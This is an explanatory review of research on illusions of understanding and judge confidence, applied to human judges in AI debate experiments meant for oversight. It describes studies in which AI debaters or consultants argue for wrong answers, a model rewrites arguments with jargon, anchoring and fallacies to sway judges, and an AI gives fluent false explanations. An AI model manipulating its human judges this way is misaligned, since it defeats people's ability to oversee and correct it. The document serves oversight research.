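A debate judge could easily make this mistake, though, because she is dealing with two debaters who evidently know the subject and will answer her questions. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may likewise feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. The judge could therefore rate her understanding highly because the explanation is in the transcript, then lower her rating when she finds that she can't give the explanation herself.

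### Rating twice and wanting to look modest

The people who copied out the description of a bedroom had learned nothing about zips, yet their ratings fell by 0.19 and 0.15 points. In the second experiment, this was about half the fall among people who explained something. People's first answers to questions about themselves are often higher than their later ones. People may also assume that a researcher who repeats a question thinks their first answer was too high. Without a control group, researchers would count this whole fall as part of the illusion.

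Wilson mentions another possibility, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be closer to average the second time. By itself this can't lower the average for a whole group, because low ratings should rise about as much as high ones fall. It would be a problem if a researcher measured the fall only among judges who had initially claimed to understand everything.

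People who have just written a poor account of how a sewing machine works may also lower their ratings to look modest. But a general wish to look modest should lower ratings after other tasks too. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013), ratings fell when people explained how a policy works but not when they listed reasons for supporting or opposing it. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, people who described how to tie a tie, cook pasta or drive from Bamberg to Nuremberg didn't significantly lower their ratings either.

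These comparisons don't fully rule out modesty, because explaining a sewing machine badly is more embarrassing than explaining pasta well. Meyers and colleagues argue that modesty can't explain why ratings for speedometers rose while the others fell. But they had people re-rate all six items on one page, and Wilson points out that this encourages people to compare their answers.

### What a judge's lower rating can show

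Even when explaining is what lowers a rating, the new rating may be less accurate than the old one. In two of the studies in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, five trained students scored each written explanation on the same seven-point scale its writer had used. In the first study, participants who had been imagining themselves in a position of power corrected their overestimates almost exactly. They lowered their ratings for devices from 2.61 to 2.10, and the scorers gave their explanations 2.14.

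In the next study, people's ratings of how well they understood zips and toilets fell from 3.38 to 3.13 after they tried to explain them. But the scorers gave the two groups 3.41 and 3.54. On average, people's first ratings were about right, and explaining made them underrate themselves. The scorers could have been too generous, and matching averages can hide large individual errors. Without the scores, though, the fall would have looked like an ordinary case of the illusion.

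Suppose a judge restates an argument and lowers her rating of her own understanding from 6 to 4. If judges who rate their understanding twice without restating the argument hardly change their ratings, restating probably caused the drop. To find out whether 6 was too high, researchers have to test how well she understood the argument. To find out whether she can identify the arguments she misunderstood, they have to compare her rating changes across several arguments, since a drop on one could equally reflect general humility or a reaction to a long transcript.

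Low ratings still aren't a reliable sign of flawed arguments. The judge who believed that a trickle of water fills the pipe could restate the dishonest debater's argument accurately, so she would have no reason to lower her rating. Another judge might notice while restating the argument that the third step doesn't follow from the second, and raise her rating because she now sees what is wrong. A less confident judge who got stuck at the same step might lower hers because she thought she had missed something, even though the flaw was in the argument.

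## Do people also overestimate how well they follow arguments and explanations given to them?

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to explain a zip or a lock from memory, but a debate judge can reread the argument. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested readers who could also reread the text. Many of them missed a plain contradiction in it and then rated their understanding of it highly.

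### Readers who missed contradictions

Ninety-four psychology students each read three short texts, about the Black Death, currency devaluation, and politics in the media. In two of the three, the last two sentences contradicted each other. The politics text, for example, reported that polls showed voters often changing their minds, then in the next sentence gave a reason for "this stability" in their opinions.

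The students knew to look for contradictions. An experimenter had shown them two examples, and they had to write down any they found. They worked at their own pace and could look back at the text. After each text, they rated how well they had understood it from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction and gave a rating of 3 or 4.

| Length of text | How the last sentence presented the contradictory claim | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and gave a rating of 3 or 4 |
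|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As something already mentioned | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | As a new point | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As something already mentioned | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As a new point | 62% | 51% |

The phrase "this stability" refers back, so a reader looks for an earlier mention of stability and finds the opposite. In the other version, the last sentence ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions", which sounds like a new conclusion. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers don't expect to find a new conclusion in the earlier text, so they add it to what they have read without comparing the two.

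The longer texts had the same last paragraph as the short ones, with two introductory paragraphs before it. Students who read the longer texts missed more contradictions, perhaps because they had more earlier ideas to connect the last sentence to. A debate transcript is likely to be much longer than three paragraphs.

The students' ratings of their own understanding gave some indication of who had missed the contradiction when the text was one paragraph long, but very little when it was three. On the one-paragraph texts, students who found the contradiction rated their understanding at 3 or 4 in 77% of cases, and students who missed it did so in 50%. On the three-paragraph texts, the figures were 83% and 76%. (These percentages come from adding up the counts that Glenberg and colleagues published.)

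Students who gave a rating of 3 out of 4 weren't claiming to have understood everything, though. If only those who gave the top rating are counted, the highest figure in the table falls from 51% to 21%. The students also expected a true-or-false test after each text. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged them to check only whether neighbouring sentences fitted together, and that people expecting an essay question might read differently. A judge who has to pick one of two answers is in much the same position as someone expecting a true-or-false test.

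Looking for errors also led students to find some that weren't there. Each student read one text without a contradiction, and students reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of 15% of the short ones and 19% of the longer ones. A judge looking for bad steps might likewise reject a good one.

Glenberg and colleagues also briefly describe two unpublished studies with a harder task. Participants read a 1,600-word text introducing size constancy, the tendency to see an object as the same size when it moves further away. A statement near the end contradicted something the earlier text implied but did not state. In the first study, 92% of the 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage with the contradiction.

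In the second study, the researchers told readers that some versions of the text were hard to understand, so that they wouldn't be embarrassed to admit difficulty. This time 95% were confident about the passage, and when the researchers interviewed them afterwards, nobody had noticed the contradiction. Only 47% had been confident that they understood the middle passage. Many readers therefore knew that they hadn't followed part of the text, but still thought they understood a later passage they were supposed to relate to it.

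This second task seems closer to judging a debate. Few debaters will contradict themselves in adjacent sentences, but a debater's conclusion may well conflict with an implication of an earlier claim, and the judge will notice only if she has worked out that implication.

The researchers' explanation for the misplaced confidence is that readers assume they understand a text until something alerts them to a problem, such as a word they don't know. This saves them from constantly stopping to check. The assumption is usually reasonable, except when the subject is unfamiliar, which is when a judge needs debaters. The judge who thought the honest debater's argument was about the force of the water got no such alert, because nothing in her interpretation conflicted with anything else she had read.

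Readers can fail to notice that an argument is bad. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* gives circular arguments as an example. They seem convincing at first because the conclusion follows from the premise, which makes the same claim in other words. Suppose a debater argues that a toilet needs a rush of water because only fast-moving water can make the bowl flush. The reader knows all the words and finds no contradiction, but she learns nothing about why the water has to be fast.

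### What a correlation of 0.24 means

Since the 1980s, researchers have usually measured metacomprehension differently, by giving one person several texts, asking her to predict how well she will do on a test of each, and then testing her. The correlation between her predictions and her scores shows how well she can tell the texts she understood from the ones she didn't.

The correlation between people's predicted and actual scores measures resolution, which is how well they can tell the texts they understood from the ones they didn't. Someone who expects to score 90%, 80% and 70% on three tests and gets 60%, 50% and 40% has overestimated herself by 30 percentage points every time, but her correlation is perfect. A low correlation therefore shows that people have trouble telling which texts they understood poorly, but not that they overestimate their understanding.

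Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies covering 145 separate groups of people. The average correlation between how well learners thought they understood texts and how well they actually did was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, likewise describe learners as strikingly poor at monitoring how well they understand texts.

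To see what a correlation of 0.24 means in practice, suppose a judge has read ten arguments and has time to reread five. She chooses the five she thinks she understood least. The table shows roughly how many of these are among the five she actually understood least, for several correlations, assuming that her ratings and her actual understanding both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Chance that she correctly says which of two arguments she understood less | Least-understood arguments among the five she rereads |
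|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.24 | 58% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 5 |

If she picked the arguments at random, she would find 2.5 of the five on average. If she relied on her own sense of what she understood, she would find 2.9. Some studies use a different coefficient, gamma, which compares how many pairs of texts a reader puts in the right order with how many she puts in the wrong order. A gamma of 0.24 means she gets 62% of the pairs right, leaving out ties. On either measure, her judgment is only slightly better than chance.

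The true figure may be higher than 0.24, because luck affects scores on tests with only a few questions. Even someone who knew exactly how well she had understood each text couldn't predict those scores perfectly. Prinz and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with people's level of education, the texts, the format of the questions and when people made their predictions. A debate judge could therefore be better or worse than the average learner at judging her own understanding. Unlike someone reading a textbook, she may hear one debater point out what she missed in the other's argument, but a debater may also be trying to mislead her.

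One reason for the low correlation is that people have no direct way of checking how much they understand. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes the feeling of understanding as an inference, although it feels like direct knowledge. People may infer that they understand something from how familiar the topic is, how easily the text reads, or how many details they remember. All of these can mislead a judge, who may, for example, remember the whole exchange without understanding it.

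Some exercises, such as summarising a text after a delay, help people judge their understanding more accurately. In *Self-regulated learning*, Hoffmann (2021) interviewed Prinz about the everyday experience of believing you have understood a text until you try to explain it to someone else.

### Arguments that people think they can make

Expository texts and mechanisms are mostly uncontroversial, whereas debaters disagree. Fisher and Keil's *The Illusion of Argument Justification* tested whether people overestimate how well they can argue for a position on controversial topics such as capital punishment, stem cell research and the existence of God.

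Participants first practised scoring other people's arguments from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded anyone whose scores for the last three arguments were too far from the average. The rest rated how well they could justify their own positions on 20 topics. They took less than six seconds per topic on average, so they can't have composed arguments in their heads. They then wrote the best argument they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again. Later versions of the experiment varied what people had to write.

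| What people wrote | People | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for their own position | 95 | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| The same, for a specified audience | 85 | 4.08 | 3.35 |
| Lists of pros and cons | 54 | 3.78 | 2.86 |
| Arguments for the position they opposed | 68 | 3.78 | 3.06 |
| Arguments for their own position, having first argued for the other side | 53 | 4.20 | 3.47 |

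Ratings fell by about 0.7 points in most versions and by 0.9 when people listed pros and cons. Fisher and Keil also asked some people to begin by writing about a time their intuition had let them down, to make them more reflective, and these people's ratings fell too.

None of these groups was compared with a control group that only rated itself twice. Judging by the small falls in the control groups of Meyers and colleagues, rating twice could account for some of the fall here, but probably not most of it. There is also separate evidence that people still overrated their arguments after writing them out. The researchers had 27 other people score 36 written arguments, with at least seven scores for each. The scores averaged 3.31, whereas the writers had given themselves 4.03 after writing.

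Some of this gap might be due to scorers who disagreed with the writer's position. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, people assessed badly justified arguments about topics such as nuclear power and euthanasia. They found it harder to see that an argument was poor when it supported what they already believed. In nine of ten comparisons, people's attitudes predicted their assessments better than their cognitive characteristics did. If Fisher and Keil's scorers had the same bias, they may have been too harsh on some arguments and too generous to others.

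People who cared more about the topics initially rated their ability to argue about them more highly (r = 0.45). Caring was not reliably associated with better arguments, as scored by other people (r = 0.12), although 36 arguments are too few to rule out a modest relationship. When people had to argue for the side they opposed, caring no longer reliably predicted their self-ratings, but those ratings still fell by 0.72 points.

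This last result is probably the most relevant to a debate judge, who may have no personal stake in whether an answer is right and has to understand arguments she wouldn't have made herself. Being neutral might spare her the extra confidence that comes with caring about a topic, but Fisher and Keil's participants still showed the rest of the illusion when they were neutral.

By contrast, listing reasons for a policy didn't lower people's ratings in Fernbach and colleagues' experiment. Fisher and Keil think the topics may explain the difference. Fernbach and colleagues used technical policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Someone may overestimate how well she understands the mechanism of such a system without believing that she has many arguments about it. Abortion has no mechanism to explain, but she has heard people argue about it for years and may feel that she could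 do the same. The results may also differ because Fernbach and colleagues asked people how well they understood a policy, while Fisher and Keil asked how well they could justify a position.

However, all of these people were rating arguments they would have to produce. People can often follow an argument they couldn't have come up with, and debate depends on this. A judge who can't reconstruct the honest debater's argument from memory may still have understood it fully when she read it. Fisher and Keil's experiments show that people misjudge their command of arguments. Glenberg and colleagues' study of readers is better evidence that people can also misjudge their understanding of an argument while they are looking at it.

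### Fluent lecturers and AI explanations

A good speaker could make the problem worse. Florida State University warns its teachers that the more fluently they explain their material, the more their students may overestimate how much they have learned. It also warns that students can become too confident if they only answer multiple-choice questions that test whether they recognise vocabulary.

A teaching guide is weaker evidence than an experiment, but its advice is consistent with Glenberg and colleagues' account. If people assume they understand until something alerts them, a speaker who avoids every awkward phrase and unfamiliar word removes some of those alerts without necessarily improving the listener's understanding. The listener also has less opportunity to check her understanding than a reader does, because the lecturer has moved on by the time she questions a step.

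AI systems can also produce fluent explanations for wrong answers. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether such explanations help people recognise what a system can't do. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. For some questions, they secretly gave the system a black-and-white version of the picture, while participants saw the colour version.

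One question asked what season a picture showed. The system correctly answered "summer" when it was given the picture in colour. When the picture was in black and white, it answered "fall" and explained, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It couldn't have seen that the trees were green, and probably produced the word "green" because trees usually are.

The researchers chose only questions that the system got right in colour and wrong in black and white. One group of 80 people saw the answers alone, and another 80 saw the answers with the explanations. Everyone rated the system's abilities on a five-point scale after each question. The table gives the ratings for the black-and-white questions, averaged over the four combinations of system and picture set.

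| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognising materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understanding the general scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to show people that the system had trouble with colour. People rated its colour recognition slightly lower than its other abilities with or without explanations. The explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour recognition, even though the system never received the colours.

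Some of these increases may have been justified. If a system explains its answer by mentioning a cylinder, and there is a cylinder in the picture, it is reasonable to think better of its ability to recognise shapes. This doesn't apply to the colour ratings, so they are the clearest evidence that the explanations misled people. The effect was limited, though. The ratings were still below the middle of the scale because people could see that the answers were wrong, which a judge who doesn't know the answer can't do.

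The systems were also much weaker than current ones. Most wrote their explanations with a slimmed-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. More capable systems may give fewer explanations that conflict with the picture in front of the user, but they can also give more persuasive reasons when they are wrong. This experiment can't show which effect would matter more.

Sieker and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which an AI system helped people classify texts or answer questions and highlighted words to explain its recommendations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. They therefore affected decisions as well as ratings, which makes the experiment closer to a judge giving a verdict.

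Neither experiment measured how well people thought they had understood the explanation, which is different from how much they trusted the explainer. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish people's satisfaction with an explanation from whether it gave them an accurate idea of how the system works. They suggest testing people's understanding directly, for example by asking why the system might fail. They also warn that more explanation might make people trust a system more without helping them understand it, and cite the illusion of explanatory depth as an example of this problem.

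The two beliefs could still affect each other. If people count others' knowledge as their own, as Sloman and Rabb's experiments suggest, an explanation that makes an AI debater seem more competent could also raise a judge's rating of her own understanding. To find out, researchers would have to ask her to rate the debater's competence and her own understanding separately, then test what she had understood.

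### Does it help to be an expert?

Choosing judges who know something about the subject may not fix overconfidence. They should understand more of the argument, but they may be no better at telling which parts they have understood.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar to them, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their college major. The paper suggests that they didn't realise how much they had forgotten. An engineer who studied fluids fifteen years ago may remember that she used to understand siphons and rate her current understanding highly, although she can no longer say why the pipe has to be full.

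This could also explain why Lawson's cycling experts did so well. They had a lot of recent experience with bicycles, so they had less chance to forget where the chain goes. If so, a judge who still works in a field may assess herself more accurately than one who only has a degree in it.

Experts may also have trouble judging what they have read. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students with varying amounts of training in physics or music theory read 16 texts on those subjects. The students rated how confident they were that they could recognise correct inferences from each text, then took a test. Students with more training in a field were worse at telling which of its texts they had understood. (Glenberg and Epstein call this calibration, but it is closer to resolution.) The students were much better at telling which field's texts they had understood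 better.

The physics students may have been rating themselves as physicists. This would give the right answer when they compared a physics text with one about harmony, but it wouldn't help them compare two physics texts, because their skill as physicists was the same for both.

Experts' low resolution may also have a less worrying cause. If an expert understands nearly every text in her field, her scores will hardly differ from one text to the next, so the correlation between her confidence and her scores will be low even if she makes few mistakes. This would do less harm than a novice's low resolution, because she would have understood most of the arguments she failed to reread.

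*Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) reports that researchers cited Glenberg and Epstein's result for almost twenty years as evidence that experts are worse than novices at judging their own understanding. One experiment with students is weak support for such a general claim. But together with *The Curse of Expertise*, the result is a reason not to assume that a more knowledgeable judge will know when she doesn't understand an argument.

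Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, suggests that professional scientists may also overestimate how well they understand things. He considers understanding an ability. For example, a person who understands how a toilet works can say what would happen if the pipe were wider or the water slower. The feeling of understanding is an unreliable sign of this ability. It still helps people decide when to stop looking for more information, but if it comes too early, they stop too soon.

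Ylikoski gives several reasons to think scientists have this problem. They have the same kind of minds as everyone else. Journals give them detailed rules for presenting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their explanation with an expert's, whereas a scientist working on an open question has no correct answer to compare hers with. Scientists also have to rely on colleagues in other fields whose work they aren't competent to assess, so they go by reputation and similar clues.

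This last situation is similar to a debate judge's. She can't check most of what the debaters know, and both of them try to impress her. If they are two copies of the same model, she can't go by their reputations either.

A judge could also easily fall into one of the confusions that Ylikoski describes, in which people think an explanation has given them understanding because they are confident that it is true. A judge who has already decided that the honest debater is right might therefore rate her understanding of the argument highly without having followed it. Her confidence in the verdict would raise her rating of her own understanding, so the two ratings would agree but would not be independent evidence.

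Scientists may also confuse understanding a theory with understanding what it describes. An economist can know what follows from each assumption in a model without being able to predict what people will do. Similarly, the judge who believed that even a trickle would fill the toilet's pipe followed the argument without understanding how a toilet works.

Ylikoski presents these as hypotheses and has no measurements of how often scientists overestimate their understanding. He thinks science has overcome many individual weaknesses by making claims explicit, writing them down and letting critics challenge them. Debate between AI systems has the same features, so his argument gives some reason for optimism about it. But the critic has to know what the explanation is meant to explain, and Ylikoski thinks scientists often leave this vague. For example, a debater who is asked about the bowl could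 give an excellent explanation of why the tank empties instead.

He suggests that people try to rewrite explanations as deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows strictly from the premises. Few good explanations already have this form, but people who try to put them into it have to state their assumptions and decide what they are explaining. This doesn't always work, because a circular argument is already a valid deduction and people can fill a gap with a word that only sounds like an explanation. For example, if one step is that the rush of water "activates" the siphon, a reader may copy it without asking what the water does to the pipe.

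## Do judges in AI debate experiments know when they are wrong?

Readers in Glenberg and colleagues' experiments missed contradictions in texts they were confident they understood. Debate judges may do the same, but researchers have mostly measured judges' confidence in their verdicts rather than in their understanding. Most experiments with human judges have found this confidence too high, but results differ on whether judges are more confident when their verdicts are right than when they are wrong.

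### Judges with practice and feedback

Michael and colleagues gave their judges unusually good reasons to report their confidence accurately. On every turn, the judge divided 100% between the two answers. Her score for the debate depended on *p*, the probability she finally gave to the correct answer, and on *t*, the number of times she had chosen to continue:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

The best possible score is 0. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 70% sure scores −0.51 if right and −1.74 if wrong. A judge who is 99% sure scores −0.01 if right and −6.64 if wrong.

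Under this rule, a judge gets her best average score by stating what she believes. Suppose she is right in 80% of the debates where she states 95% confidence. She averages −0.92 on those debates, but would have averaged −0.72 by stating 80%. Her overconfidence lowers her score by the same amount as four extra rounds in each debate would.

The judge's screen showed what she would score depending on which answer was correct. She learned the correct answer right after the debate, and a leaderboard ranked the judges by average score. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. All of them both debated and judged, so they could learn from experience how people defend a wrong answer.

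The judges had almost no information besides the debate, because the questions were about fiction they hadn't read. In 91% of the debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the debates between people and in 74% of the consultancies. Michael and colleagues describe the judges as fairly well calibrated on debates overall, but overconfident when their confidence was high.

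A supervisor would most like to rely on high-confidence verdicts. Under this scoring rule, overconfidence also gives a judge a reason to stop early. If she is 90% sure and well calibrated, she expects to score −0.47 by stopping now. Learning the answer for certain would gain her 0.47 points, enough to offset the penalty for up to nine more rounds. If she is 99% sure, she expects −0.08, so another round is worthwhile only if it removes most of her remaining doubt. A judge who should be 90% sure but feels 99% sure will therefore see little point in continuing.

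Some judges stopped too soon. In 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the final verdict. We can't tell from this how sure those judges felt, and some may have just wanted to avoid the penalty for another round.

In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that human judges were up to 88% accurate on the same kind of reading question, this time with AI debaters. Judges this accurate can't be overconfident by much on average. A judge who is 90% sure of every verdict is overconfident by 6 percentage points if 84% of her verdicts are right, and by 40 if half are. Later experiments used questions on which human judges did much worse.

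### Hearing one side

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. Together they completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which the language model GPT-4o filled the roles of debaters and consultant. The judges could ask questions, and they rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100 before and after each session.

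Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The judges were overconfident after both, especially when they gave ratings above 80. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Part of the difference between 0.231 and 0.335 comes from accuracy. A judge like Ada in the earlier example, who always gives the same rating and whose rating matches her accuracy, would score 0.210 if she got 70.1% of her verdicts right and 0.240 if she got 60.0% right. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.10 difference. The rest must come from better calibration after debate, better resolution, or both.

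The same comparison makes debate look worse than the headline figures do. The judges of debates scored 0.231, which is worse than the 0.210 Ada would have scored by saying 70% every time. Miscalibration hurt their score more than separating right verdicts from wrong ones helped it.

The confidence scale may partly explain this. On a question with two answers, a judge should never pick one that she thinks is only 30% likely to be correct. A judge who reports a confidence of 30 out of 100 probably means that she is guessing, and a guess is right about half the time. Treating her rating as a probability of 30% in the Brier formula penalises her too heavily when she is right. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a probability for each answer.

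Consultancy also made some judges more confident in their wrong answers. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate (20.0% against 9.9%). In the 140 sessions where a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge was still right at the end only 49.3% of the time.

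Carro and colleagues found the same thing with different questions. Each judge chose between two statements about one scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. The table compares average confidence with accuracy before and after each procedure. The last two rows cover people who read a debate and then discussed it, so "before" in those rows means after the debate but before the discussion.

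| Procedure | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after | Confidence minus accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3%, then 48.8% | 57.4, then 73.4 | 6, then 25 |
| Reading a debate | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 58.2, then 67.9 | 17, then 10 |
| Discussion with other people | 63.0%, then 62.2% | 65.8, then 71.1 | 3, then 9 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 54.3%, then 57.1% | 71.1, then 76.1 | 17, then 19 |

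Judges who talked to a consultant became 16 points more confident but no more accurate. Judges who read a debate became 10 points more confident, but their accuracy rose by more, so they became less overconfident. Discussing the debate with other judges afterwards made them more confident but no more accurate.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain for accuracy than for confidence. The people who read a debate happened to start ten points less accurate than those who talked to a consultant, so they had more room to improve. Final accuracy was 57.6% among the 92 people in the debate group and 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy group, a difference that chance alone could explain in groups this small. The rise in confidence after consultancy is probably real, because it was large and appeared in both experiments.

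One possible reason, in line with Glenberg and colleagues' account of reading, is that nothing alerts the judge when a consultant leaves out an inconvenient passage. But the judges of the COVID-19 claims were also overconfident after debates, so an opponent doesn't alert people to everything they have missed.

Both experiments also suggest that people who start out unsure get more from a debate. Among the judges of COVID-19 claims, those who were least confident at first were right 76.7% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.7% for the most confident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose about four percentage points more for less confident people than for others, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a judge who overestimates how much she already knows about the subject may also learn less from the debaters.

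### Are the surest judges more often right?

Keeping only the most confident verdicts worked for Cleo, the overconfident judge in the earlier example. Carro and colleagues tried this on a pool of verdicts that people gave after reading a debate. Of all the verdicts, 61.3% were correct. Accuracy was 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% among those with a confidence of at least 85, but only 27.6% of the verdicts met the higher cut-off.

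The pool held at most about 340 verdicts, so fewer than 100 met that cut-off. The margin of error on the 75.0% is therefore at least eight points either way, so the difference between 74.0% and 75.0% is too small to be meaningful. But an improvement of nearly 14 points is large enough to be useful if it holds up.

Carro and colleagues also tested weighting judges' votes by confidence. They formed 72 groups of three judges, with the judges in each group having read the same debate. Majority voting chose the right answer in 62.5% of the groups, and confidence-weighted voting in 65.3%. The researchers take this as further evidence that confidence is informative, but the difference is only two groups.

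Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that judges' accuracy hardly varied with their confidence. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story and couldn't ask questions. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the 107 who gave a 6 or a 7 were right less than half the time.

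All the judges did badly, not just the confident ones. Based on the counts that Liu and colleagues published, about 52% of all verdicts were correct, so being right less than half the time was close to average. The result shows that confidence was no use for telling which judges were right, but it doesn't show that high confidence was a sign of error.

| | Liu and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
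|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four detective stories | 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology |
| Debates | Nearly all altered to favour one side, then screened | Not selected for their effect on judges |
| Accuracy of all verdicts | About 52% | 61.3% |
| Surest verdicts | 6 or 7 out of 7 (29% of judges) | At least 85 out of 100 (27.6% of verdicts) |
| Accuracy of the surest verdicts | Below 50% | 75.0% |

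The different confidence scales probably don't explain the disagreement. A 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage, so the seven-point scale can't show whether a judge is well calibrated. But it can still identify the most confident judges, and the two groups in the table make up about the same share of the total. Differences in the manipulation, the choice of debates and the task are more likely explanations.

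#### The manipulation

Liu and colleagues started with one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then had a language model produce 64 new versions by rewriting one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. In some versions, that side kept returning to the debate's opening facts so that judges would interpret everything else in light of them. In others, it was long-winded, used legal or forensic jargon, or relied on a fallacy such as a false dilemma. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half the versions and the innocent suspect in the other half.

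Rewriting a side's arguments moved judges towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect was similar for all four methods, but none was statistically significant alone, with about 75 judges each. It also depended on whether the side spoke first or second. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker. Rewriting the first speaker's arguments didn't raise that share (66.9%), but rewriting the second speaker's lowered it to 49.7%. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this contrast may be partly chance.

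The rewriting can't explain the judges' poor overall accuracy, because they were right about 51% of the time in the ordinary debates too. It helped the true side as often as the false one, but it may have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. With each extra point of confidence, the odds that a judge had sided with the rewritten arguments rose by 19%. For example, if 55% of judges with a confidence of 4 chose that side, about 67% of those with a confidence of 7 would have done so. If jargon makes judges surer of both true and false answers, their confidence is a less reliable sign of which answer is true.

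This trend was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was one of many that Liu and colleagues examined. Only 21 judges in the ordinary debates rated their confidence 6 or 7, which is far too few to check whether confidence is informative when nobody has tampered with the arguments.

#### The choice of debates

Before showing a rewritten debate to people, Liu and colleagues gave it to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated a new version. People therefore saw only debates that had already swayed at least one of the models. Each side also had to score at least 27 out of 30 for debating quality, so judges couldn't tell who was right by noticing that one side argued badly. In an ordinary debate, noticing that might be one of the better reasons for confidence.

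The stories come from a website where readers vote on who is guilty, and Liu and colleagues picked the innocent person whom readers suspected most. Carro and colleagues note that confidence can partly reflect how popular an opinion is. If so, it should be a worse guide to accuracy on questions that most people get wrong than on those that most people get right. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the easiest story and 29% for the hardest. If confidence was equally high on both stories, the mostly right verdicts on one and the mostly wrong verdicts on the other would cancel out in the combined results.

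With only four stories, one misleading case can change the overall result. The small number of stories also makes another of Liu and colleagues' findings hard to interpret. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which the researchers attribute to speaking order. But each story had a fixed order, and the true side spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the difference could be due to the stories alone.

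Carro and colleagues also made their false statements plausible, but they generated debates for all 100 of their questions and didn't discard the ones that misled no one, so their result is probably a better guide to debates on a mixture of questions. Liu and colleagues told the AI models which methods to use. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often a debater would come up with those methods unprompted, but it is a better guide to what might happen if debaters learned to use them.

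#### The task

Some people know that airlines once flew passengers faster than sound, whereas nobody could know from general knowledge who stole a fictional necklace. Someone with that knowledge of airlines might be right and very sure after reading a debate about supersonic aircraft, just as a plumber could judge the debate about the toilet without following it. Confidence would then predict accuracy because it reflects what people already knew. It might stop predicting accuracy on questions beyond anyone's knowledge, which are the questions debate is meant for.

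Carro and colleagues' data give this explanation only mixed support. Before the debate, they asked everyone a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. Among the 92 people who only read a debate, those with the wrong general belief were right 44% of the time afterwards, compared with 70% for the others. Yet those with the wrong belief were slightly more confident (69.6 against 66.2). Among the 216 judges used for the votes, who included people from the discussion groups, those with the correct belief were slightly more confident (69.3 against 65.8). Prior knowledge clearly made people more accurate but doesn't seem to have made them much more confident.

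Michael and colleagues' judges also had no prior knowledge, yet their confidence was fairly well calibrated, so a lack of knowledge doesn't by itself make confidence useless. However, these judges could question the debaters, read exact quotations from the story, and learn from each mistake, while Liu and colleagues' judges read six speeches, gave one verdict, and never found out whether it was right.

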